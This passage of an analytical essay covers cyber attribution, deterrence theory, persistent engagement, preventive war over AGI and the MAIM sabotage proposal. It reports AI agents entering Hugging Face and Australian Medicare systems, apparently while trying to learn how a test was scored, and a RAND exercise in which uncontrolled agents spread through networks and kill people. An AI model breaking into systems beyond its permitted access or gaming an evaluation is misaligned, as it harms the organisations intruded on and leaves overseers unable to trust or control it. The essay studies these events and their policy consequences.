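In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin similarly distinguishes between the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. In his invented example, someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a man called George is controlling from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. Two weeks earlier, the head of the group had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service, who complained about something going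 on at a Defense Department site in San Francisco but did not mention hacking.

Investigators could trace the attack to Arkansas with technical evidence, and perhaps on to Greece if the authorities there helped. They would probably need other sources, such as informants or intercepted messages, to show that George was at the keyboard. Better computer forensics would not settle whether a complaint over dinner makes the Russian state responsible, because that is largely a legal and political judgement.

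Real investigators have made several kinds of mistake. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a case from 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. The Defense Department found intrusions coming from Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iran made the opposite mistake when Stuxnet, a malicious program that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or sabotage by insiders. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a Russian intrusion that was really a security test by hackers working for the party's own Michigan branch.

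The intention behind an attack is often the hardest part of attribution. Experts suspected the Chinese government of the Titan Rain intrusions into American networks in the early 2000s. But Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that Chinese civilians could have acted on their own, or another country could have made China look responsible.

The attacker is also uncertain, because it knows what it did but not how good the victim's evidence is, as the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye points out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). Nye regards attribution as a matter of degree and thinks it is often good enough for some deterrence. A government may be privately confident and still struggle to convince the public. When Washington blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many technical experts doubted it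 until a press leak suggested that American spies had access to North Korean networks. The leak made the accusation more believable but exposed the source. The think tank ORF America observes that public attributions are rare compared with the number of incidents, and the risk of exposing sources may help explain why.

### The deterrence condition with weak attribution

In the earlier calculation, with a prize of 10 and a punishment of 40, a 0.20 chance of a response was enough to deter. For a cyberattack, suppose that the chance of detection is 0.5, the chance of attribution is 0.6 and the chance that the defender is willing to respond is 0.5. These figures are again invented. The chance of a response is

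r = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

and the challenger can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 from attacking, so the threat fails. The shortfall is small. Raising attribution from 0.6 to 0.8 would close it, as would raising detection from 0.5 to about 0.67.

A punishment of 40 is a high estimate, though. Governments usually respond to data theft or disruption with sanctions or indictments, if they respond at all. If the attacker loses only 10 when punished, the threshold rises to 0.50, and r would be only 0.25 even with perfect attribution.

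The calculation also treats the chance of attribution as fixed, when it partly depends on what other attackers are doing. Suppose two states, A and B, attack equally often, and certain technical traces are three times as likely to appear if B is responsible than if A is. A victim that finds those traces should be 75 per cent confident that B did it. If A starts attacking four times as often as B, the same traces should leave the victim only 43 per cent confident. A victim that retaliates only when a suspect is more likely than not to be guilty will no longer retaliate against B, although neither B's methods nor the victim's forensics have changed.

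B then has a reason to attack more often. Baliga and colleagues show that one state's aggression makes every other potential attacker more aggressive too. A state's notoriety also gives other attackers a reason to impersonate it. American officials say that Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of the Sony attack. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

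Better attribution can even weaken deterrence. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that B is responsible for each of ten attacks, and B did carry out seven of them. If the government retaliates whenever it is at least 60 per cent sure, it punishes B for all ten. Now suppose better forensics show that B certainly committed four of the attacks and is 50 per cent likely to have committed each of the other six. The government then retaliates only for the four, so B escapes punishment for three of its seven attacks. The government also stops punishing B for the three attacks by others, which is a real gain, but this gives B no extra reason to hold back because those attacks did not depend on B's choice.

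In Baliga and colleagues' model, a government does better if it can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. The best policy is harsher after some kinds of evidence but may be milder when the evidence is very ambiguous. It also concentrates on the adversaries who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker it cannot reliably identify by signalling its ability to retaliate. In practice, the secrecy of exploits limits what the defender can show.

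These models help with the question of who attacked, but say little about intention, because each attacker in them is a single decision-maker.

### Nye's four means of dissuasion

Nye thinks people are pessimistic about cyber deterrence because they picture nuclear deterrence, which was meant to prevent every attack. He compares cyber deterrence to deterring crime, which is useful even if it often fails. He describes four ways to dissuade an attacker: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. The example above, in which the attacker expects to gain 2.5, shows how they work together.

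A government can punish a cyberattack with diplomacy, sanctions, a cyberattack of its own or, in extreme cases, armed force. Having a harsher punishment available helps when attribution is weak. For example, with r at 0.15, a punishment of about 57 would deter an attack that a punishment of 40 would not. But a threat to respond to stolen files becomes less credible as the threatened punishment gets harsher.

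Denial includes better defences and resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and keep functioning. Neither requires the victim to know who the attacker is. Defences that halve the attack's chance of success lower the threshold to 0.11, as before, so even the weak threat of 0.15 is enough to deter it. Nye expects basic security measures to stop most unsophisticated attackers and force others to spend more time and money. He also expects a major power's military or intelligence agencies to get through most defences if they keep trying.

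Entanglement means that a successful attack would also hurt the attacker. A Chinese attack on the American power grid, for example, would damage an economy that China trades with. The attacker suffers this loss even if nobody detects the attack or works out who was responsible, so in the numerical example any loss above 2.5 would be enough to deter. Nye's evidence that governments think this way comes from 2009, when the Chinese military wanted to sell some of the country's dollar holdings to punish Washington for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank objected that the sale would be expensive for China, and the government agreed. North Korea has far less to lose from disrupting the world economy.

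Norms work by damaging the reputation of a state that breaks them. Someone has to identify the state, but the victim does not have to be willing to retaliate. The chance of exposure in the example is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the loss of reputation would have to be worth a little over 8 to deter the attack. Nye recommends norms against attacking certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime, because a ban on cyber weapons themselves would be almost impossible to verify when a weapon may differ from a harmless program by a single line of code.

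The most encouraging case involves Chinese theft of commercial secrets. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 and let it be known in the summer of 2015 that it was considering sanctions. That September, Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Nye, writing soon afterwards, was unsure whether the promise would hold. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) reports that China later cut such operations drastically, according to American officials and the security company FireEye. Naming individuals and threatening sanctions seem to have worked against a government that cared about its reputation and its exports.

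The case is weaker evidence about political interference, which the Russian government may value more. In 2016 Barack Obama reportedly warned Vladimir Putin about interfering in the American election, and Russian hacking seemed to slow. Critics said the Russians had already achieved their main aims.

### The case for constant contact

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, who developed cyber persistence theory, consider deterrence the wrong basis for security in cyberspace below the level of war. In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021) cite Nye as an example of someone who stretches the idea of deterrence to cover things it does not explain. Nye had already called this mainly a question of words. The practical disagreement is over whether a state should wait for an attack and threaten to respond, or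 act continuously.

Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett argue that networks keep rival states in constant contact, so each can always look for weaknesses in the others' systems. Most intrusions are too small to justify a severe punishment, but their benefits add up. For example, a hundred intrusions worth 1 each bring in more than one attack worth 10, but none of them alone would make a punishment of 40 believable. *Letter to the Editor* (2023) gives the example of North Korea, which has used cyber theft to help fund its missile and nuclear programmes. A government that waits for an attack serious enough to punish may lose a great deal to smaller intrusions without ever seeing one.

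Instead, they want states to keep the initiative by finding and fixing their own weaknesses before rivals exploit them, and by exploiting their rivals' weaknesses. US Cyber Command adopted a version of this approach, called "persistent engagement", in 2018. The command has sent teams to countries such as Montenegro and Ukraine to look for hostile activity on their networks and learn how the attackers work. In March 2022 the FBI dismantled a Russian network of hijacked computers before Russia had used it against American interests. Goldman works for Cyber Command, so the three are partly defending a policy that one of them helps carry out.

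They still rely on deterrence against cyberattacks that would do as much damage as an armed attack, and think it appears to work there. Jon Lindsay, whom Nye quotes, reached a similar view, writing that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". The disagreement is therefore mostly about lesser attacks. Some observers think persistent engagement can help deter those too. *Deterrence in cyberspace*, an article in The Strategist, says it can reinforce deterrence by raising attackers' costs. Fischerkeller and colleagues accept that a long campaign might have this effect, but insist that persistent engagement is an alternative to a strategy of deterrence.

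### Do cyber operations escalate?

The public record is fairly reassuring about whether constant cyberattacks between states would lead to war. Stuxnet destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges. In 2012, an attack that many blamed on Iran destroyed about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. In December 2015, an attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off some 225,000 customers for several hours. Stuxnet and the Aramco attack did not start wars, and Ukraine and Russia were already in conflict. Some victims retaliated. Some analysts think Iran disrupted American banks in 2012 and 2013 in response to Stuxnet, but that exchange stayed well below armed conflict.

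Governments have occasionally responded to hackers with force. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first such response to a cyber threat by a state. Israel and Hamas were already in an armed conflict, however, so the bombing is poor evidence that a cyberattack can start one.

Fischerkeller and colleagues conclude that cyber operations have not caused escalation in everyday competition between nuclear powers. Their letter gives no data for this, but the known cases fit it. They are much more cautious about crises, because no state has used cyber operations in a military crisis between nuclear-armed equals. They say nobody knows whether such operations would calm a crisis, make it worse or suggest a lack of resolve. They also reject the popular idea that cyber operations give leaders a safe way to back down.

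Their caution is sensible, since governments choose operations they expect to get away with. The lack of wars may show that governments choose carefully rather than that cyberattacks are safe. There have also been few serious cases. If there had been 30, each with a 3 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance of no war would still be about 40 per cent.

Healey and Snyder suggest that the calm in cyber conflict may have little to do with cyberspace. Great powers have avoided attacking each other directly by any means, and they may behave differently online once their wider relations get worse. Some historians think colonial rivalry gave European powers a way to release tension in the decades before 1914, but Healey and Snyder point out that it eventually stopped working. The strike team that went to Abu Dhabi in 1998 also shows that a government preparing for war may read a minor intrusion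 as part of the enemy's plan.

### Does persistence make cyberspace more stable?

Persistence theorists also argue that constant contact can make competition more predictable. They think rivals learn through repeated action which behaviour the other side will tolerate, much as Schelling thought adversaries could reach limits by tacit bargaining. Healey and Snyder find this part of the theory the least convincing.

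They compare a stable system to a thermostat, which corrects a change in temperature. Cyber competition would correct itself this way only if attacking became less worthwhile as states did more of it, or if defence became cheaper than attack. They see no sign of either. They think retaliation could instead provoke more retaliation, because each side regards its own operations as acceptable and the other's as a breach of the rules. According to American intelligence, Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he believed Washington had organised the leak of the Panama Papers and the exposure of Russian doping in sport. The United States then retaliated for the interference.

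The risk of escalation also depends on what the rivals want. In what Healey and Snyder call balanced competition, both want to gain what they can but neither expects to win, so each may conclude on its own that escalation is not worthwhile. If each hopes to dominate, the prospect of losing is more frightening, and both may take larger risks before giving way. Healey and Snyder think Russia, China and the United States have moved towards competition for dominance, and quote a Pentagon official who said the United States "must dominate the cyber domain".

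Critics of persistent engagement mainly argue that eight years of it have produced no obvious fall in the number or severity of attacks by states. They also object that its supporters have never said what would count as failure. Under the theory, the only response to continued attacks is more effort.

Based on their earlier writings, Fischerkeller and his colleagues might reply that a state could suffer as many intrusions as before and still be better off, because they value persistent engagement for what it stops rivals from gaining. But Healey and Snyder say the consequences of the attacks are also getting worse, and stability was one of Cyber Command's stated goals. Fischerkeller and Harknett also used 15 years of increasing attacks as evidence that deterrence had failed, and by that standard persistent engagement has not done well either. However, neither trend shows how many attacks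 would have occurred under another policy.

The theory does better as a description. A sympathetic review in War on the Rocks found that it held up in the early part of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, since it had predicted that outright cyber warfare would be rare and most operations would stay below the level of violence. Healey and Snyder accept that it describes recent cyber conflict well and that disrupting attackers may be useful. The persistence theorists have a strong case that threats of severe punishment do not stop minor intrusions, but they have not shown that continual operations against rivals lead to stability. This matters for AI because much of the theft and spying that developers worry about would also fall below the level of war.

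### Acts that no leader ordered

Cyber strategists have long dealt with criminals and hackers who act without a government's approval. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, add cases in which no person decided to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Another case became public in September, in which a developer's agents had entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

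The Hugging Face case shows that answering one of the three questions of attribution may not answer the others. The intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI said it had found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If a government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was behind the attack, the company might have honestly but mistakenly denied it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how a test they were taking was scored. That is a motive of a sort, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted.

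Lin separates malicious incidents from accidents, and says attribution usually becomes a concern only once investigators suspect intentional harm. An intrusion by an AI agent fits neither category well. The agent may break into a system through a long series of steps that look as deliberate as a human intruder's, while the company running it regards the intrusion as an accident.

The threat of retaliation can influence how carefully a firm tests and contains its agents, even though it cannot deter an attack the firm never decided to make. Suppose precautions cost 2 a year and reduce the yearly chance of an intrusion from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If the victim always identifies the firm, a penalty above 25 makes the precautions worth buying. If the victim identifies the firm only 60 per cent of the time, the penalty has to exceed about 42. This is a reason to hold firms responsible even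 for harm they did not intend. But a firm that faces a heavy penalty has less reason to admit responsibility, and its own records may be the best evidence. A lower penalty for prompt disclosure would give firms more reason to come forward.

Holding a state responsible for a private firm's agents is harder to justify. Lin notes that states are usually accountable for acts that come from their territory, with important and controversial exceptions. A state could reasonably have a duty to investigate, share evidence and make the firm stop. Nye describes a similar norm of states helping with forensic work on attacks that originate within their borders. A victim can also judge how the firm's government responds to a complaint more easily than what that government intended beforehand.

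That test would matter more between enemies than between friends. If an American company's agents entered a Chinese government system, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that Washington knew nothing about it. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent, and that excuse becomes more believable as real runaway agents cause more incidents. In the earlier example with two equally active attackers, the evidence made the victim 75 per cent confident that B was guilty. If runaway agents also caused twice as many intrusions as B and left these traces as often as A does, the victim's confidence would fall to 50 per cent.

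### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In *Infinite Potential*, RAND researchers Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise about how officials might respond when they cannot tell a foreign attack from an AI agent acting alone. The runs took place over two months from the spring of 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

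The two-hour exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and the government did not know who was behind them. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer systems.

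The players' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought had attacked:

| Suspected author | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

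The players thought they could not combine these responses. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in securing the world's networks. Acting against the most likely culprit would therefore be risky. If mobilising against a guilty China brought a gain of 50 and mobilising against an innocent one brought a loss of 80, the government would need to be about 62 per cent sure of China's guilt before acting. A suspicion of 50 per cent would not be enough, even if every other suspect were much less likely.

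Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, so the pressure to act rather than wait for better evidence would be greatest when they knew least about who was responsible. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, even before they knew whether any state had caused it.

The exercise is better evidence of which questions officials would ask than of what a government would do. Smith and colleagues summarise discussions rather than votes, and the researchers made small changes to the scenario between runs. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the players did not have to respond to its suspicions or its reaction to an American mobilisation. Their two-hour discussion of a war also had no real consequences for them.

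In every run, players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Most of these are forms of denial or resilience, which a government can begin before it knows who attacked.

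## Preventive attack and the threat of sabotage

Most recorded cyberattacks did their harm immediately, and the victim then had to decide how to respond. Rivalry over advanced AI gives governments a reason to attack earlier, because a rival's project might leave them helpless in a few years. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to a rival that seems about to strike, as in Schelling's story of the burglar. A government that fears decline therefore has a motive for war even if it is sure nobody plans to attack it this year.

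### Why a shift of power can cause a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments that know war is costly do not settle their disputes instead. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 0.05. The first state can expect 0.55 from a war and the second 0.35. These add up to only 0.90, so both do better than fighting if they divide the prize peacefully and the first state gets between 0.55 and 0.65.

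One of Fearon's explanations for war is that governments have private information about their strength and reasons to lie about it. Another is that they sometimes cannot commit to keeping a bargain. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep the promise. Robert Powell developed this second explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which traces several apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts of power.

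A model with two periods shows how the problem arises. Each period has a prize worth 1, and a war in the first period settles who gets both. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a war in the second period with probability p2, and fighting costs it c. If it attacks now, it can expect 2·p1 − c. If it waits, the most its rival can offer in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rival will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is p2 − c, or nothing if that figure is negative. The declining state therefore attacks if

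2·p1 − c > 1 + max(0, p2 − c)

Suppose p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.1, so the state is likely to win now but very unlikely to win later. If c is 0.05, attacking is worth 1.15 and waiting is worth 1.05, so the state attacks. If c is 0.3, attacking is worth 0.90 and waiting is worth 1, so it waits. With these chances of winning, it attacks whenever c is below 0.2.

In the first case, both governments can see a better outcome than war. A promise of 0.15 in the second period would keep the declining state at peace. The rising state could give up the entire first prize, hand over the 0.15 and still end up with 0.85, compared with 0.75 from a war. But when the second period comes, it has to offer only 0.05 to avoid a war, and the declining state knows this.

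The shift also has to be large. With c at 0.05, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to below 0.2. If that chance will fall only to 0.4, waiting is worth 1.35 and the state has no reason to attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both rivals became established nuclear powers.

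### Attacking without proof

The model takes the shift of power as given, but states usually become stronger by building something, and they can choose not to. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added this decision in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If a rival can see the buildup, and the resulting shift in power would be large enough to justify a war, the state does not start building because it expects to be attacked before it finishes, so the threat of preventive war keeps the peace without being carried out.

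If a rival would only sometimes detect a state's effort to build a new capability, the state may gamble on building it in secret, and the rival may attack without proof. The rival may therefore attack a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

An invented case shows why a lack of evidence may not prevent a war. A government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme. Its spies would find such a programme 60 per cent of the time and never report one that does not exist. They find nothing, which lowers the chance to about 15 per cent. If the programme would do the government 100 units of harm and an attack would do it 10, it should attack whenever the chance is above 10 per cent, so it attacks a rival that probably has no programme. If its spies would find a programme 90 per cent of the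 time, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 4 per cent, and the government would not attack.

For AI, this result supports both sides of the argument about sabotage. A threat to attack dangerous projects could work without any attacks if rivals could see which projects were dangerous. If Arnold is right that they mostly cannot, AI falls in the second case.

### What leaders believe about AGI

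RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that RAND published in 2025 as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They set out the factors that push states towards preventive attack and consider how each applies. They ask whether a state might fight to deny AGI's advantages to a rival, the usual preventive motive, or to secure those advantages for itself.

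The newsletter Import AI summarizes the study as finding that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that this puts policy researchers in a difficult position, because convincing leaders that AI will transform the world may also give them a reason to attack, but keeping them ignorant is hardly responsible.

In the two-period model, a leader who thinks AGI's effects will be permanent needs much less evidence before attacking than one who expects to catch up. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will drop from 0.6 to 0.1 if AGI is as powerful as some people expect, and will otherwise stay at 0.6. With c at 0.05, the state attacks only if it is more than 80 per cent sure of the drop. If it also thinks the winner will keep its advantage for a very long time, so that the second period is worth ten times as much as the first, it attacks if it thinks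 the chance of the drop is above 8 per cent.

According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on the geopolitical risks of the race to artificial general intelligence, uncertainty might also make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

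In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that the dangerous beliefs are true. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Discoveries would still need testing and factories would still need building, so a lead in AI would take years to become a lead in power. In the model, p2 would then never fall far enough below p1 to justify an attack. Mazarr also reports that neither government seems to expect a sudden shift. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

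This is reassuring for now, but such beliefs could change quickly after one alarming result. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China are less convinced than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might be taken by surprise and have to decide quickly how to respond.

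### The MAIM proposal

The idea behind MAIM is that this temptation to attack could restrain the race. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

A rival has two reasons to fear another state's bid for AI dominance. If the state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, it could dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system could threaten everyone, including the state's allies. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would address only the first fear, and rivals would have little reason to believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly consider preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit not to use AGI for domination. Delaney suggests that Washington might train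 its systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor that lacks the same safeguard, but he doubts that it would accept such a strong constraint.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become enormous.

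Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) claim that it is already the default condition, because states can spy on and sabotage AI projects fairly easily and nobody can reliably protect them. Hypersonic missiles can reach any data centre above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could attack it during construction. Hackers and disloyal employees would remain a threat after it opened. On this view, the threat of sabotage can restrain states without a treaty, as long as they recognise the situation they are in.

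The paper arranges the possible attacks in a ladder:

| Stage | Examples | How the paper regards it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace messages, getting into their phones and offices | The first step, needed to choose targets |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Hard to distinguish from ordinary faults |
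| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres, cooling systems or power plants, deleting code | For use when covert methods are too limited |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them | Probably unnecessary |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | For dire circumstances |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence, which they say also needed deliberate maintenance. They want states to explain the escalation ladder to one another, so that a victim does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States would also develop better cyberattacks to reduce the need for missiles, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help attackers avoid disrupting ordinary commercial services. AI systems might eventually carry out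 some inspections, checking a rival's code and reporting only whether the rival was following the rules. States would agree not to fortify their projects, an idea modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles. They would also keep advanced chips away from rogue governments and terrorists, who might not respond to the threat of sabotage.

They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Its purpose is to delay superintelligence and give states a reason to accept inspections in the meantime.

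### Which project justifies an attack?

Several critics first object that there is no clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a state can approach superintelligence in small steps. If AI did 40 per cent of a laboratory's research last month and does 45 per cent this month, no government would risk a war over the difference, or over the next five-point increase.

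The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, also has doubts about MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) does not object to force as such, since it begins by recalling a proposal to destroy illegal data centres by airstrike. It argues that deterrence needs a red line that a state must cross to get what it wants, and that other states can monitor and explain clearly. A line drawn at fully automated research would leave almost no time to respond. Crossing an earlier line would be hard to distinguish from normal business, because a model that is very good at programming is usually good at AI research too. Developers also cannot predict what their next model will do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training.

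Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a useful red line and that deterrence does not need a precise one anyway. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Courts also apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable". States could begin with a vague line and clarify it through talks or, if these failed, through minor acts of sabotage.

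They are right that a threat can be vague and still deter. In the power grid example, however, the main uncertainty is how much damage would bring a nuclear response, and both sides would know that the power had gone out. With AI research, the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened at all. Sabotage meant as a warning may also go unrecognised. A developer whose training run fails may think it has a software fault, and one that suspects sabotage may not know which of its projects prompted it.

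MIRI also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spying and move on to inspections as rivals came to prefer them. This might resolve the circularity, but the threat would rely on the weakest information in its early years. MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor that limit more easily, but states would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI to respect it.

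### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The threat of sabotage deters a state only if it believes that its rival would attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat is credible, because the victim could threaten to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. Governments also still regard training an AI model as a normal commercial activity and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

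In the two-period model, this argument is about c, the cost of attacking. A war between nuclear powers could cost more than the two prizes together, in which case attacking would never be worthwhile. MAIM's advantage is that covert sabotage costs far less than war. A government that would not attack at a cost of 0.3 might do so at 0.05, as long as the victim did not respond by starting a war. Sabotage would also have to settle the dispute, as war does in the model, and it is far from certain that it would.

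Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger. They say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that security agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is an aggressive act, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence.

There is some evidence that people with government experience think along these lines. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes wrote that the United States should prepare options in case China reached AGI first. He suggested sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and listed missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. His list follows much the same order as the MAIM ladder,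 though it is not government policy.

Data centres have also become military targets. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but did not attack it. These events support the claim that data centres are vulnerable, since cheap drones were enough to disrupt them. They are much weaker evidence about MAIM's threat, because Iran was not known to be trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the data centres were not on the territory of a nuclear power.

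### Sabotage that only delays

Even a determined attacker might not be able to stop a project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) responds to the proposal. One of its objections, as Mazarr summarises it, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could spread training over many sites, move it after an attack or rebuild what it had lost.

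Cyberattacks have similar limits. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers watch training runs closely and save copies of the model as they go, so they can return to the last good version after an attack. They can also switch off the power to stop malicious code from spreading through their hardware.

Mutual sabotage might not help the state that is behind. Suppose the leader needs 12 months of undisturbed work to reach a decisive capability and its rival needs 18. If each slows the other's work by 30 per cent, the leader will need about 17 months and the rival about 26. The leader still finishes first, and its lead grows from six months to more than eight. The trailing state benefits only if its sabotage is more effective than the leader's, or if it steals the leader's model. Theft would narrow the gap without destroying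 anything, and it may do more than any other action on the ladder to remove the motive for war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attackers could exploit the supply chain for AI chips as well as the exposed data centres, and that this supply chain is fragile enough for powerful states to block for months or years. Defending against all these threats would take money and time, so a developer that tried would fall behind its competitors. This is a reasonable description of the near future, but it is weaker for a government that has decided its survival is at stake, because it would probably pay for the defences and accept the delay.

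Rehman and his colleagues also object that successful sabotage leaves a state little worse off than giving up would, since it loses the programme either way. The earlier deterrence threshold was G/(G + C), where G is the value of the prize and C is the punishment on top of losing it. If sabotage only takes away the prize, C is close to 0 and the threshold is close to 1, so the threat works only if the attack is almost certain to succeed. If the prize is worth 160 and the attack also destroys investments worth 20, the threshold is still 0.89.

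The available attacks probably fall well short of that. Delaney lists six, from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics over a wide area, and thinks China is much less likely to choose the severe ones. The attacks a rival is most likely to carry out are therefore the least likely to succeed. To take invented figures, if there is an 80 per cent chance that China uses cyberattacks and a 20 per cent chance that they work if used, the chance that they stop the project is 16 per cent. If the figures for missiles are 10 and 70 per cent, the chance is 7 per cent.

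A state could raise C by threatening things unrelated to AI, which is the top rung of the MAIM ladder. MIRI notes that this would change the threat from denial to punishment, and that punishment usually carries a greater risk of escalation.

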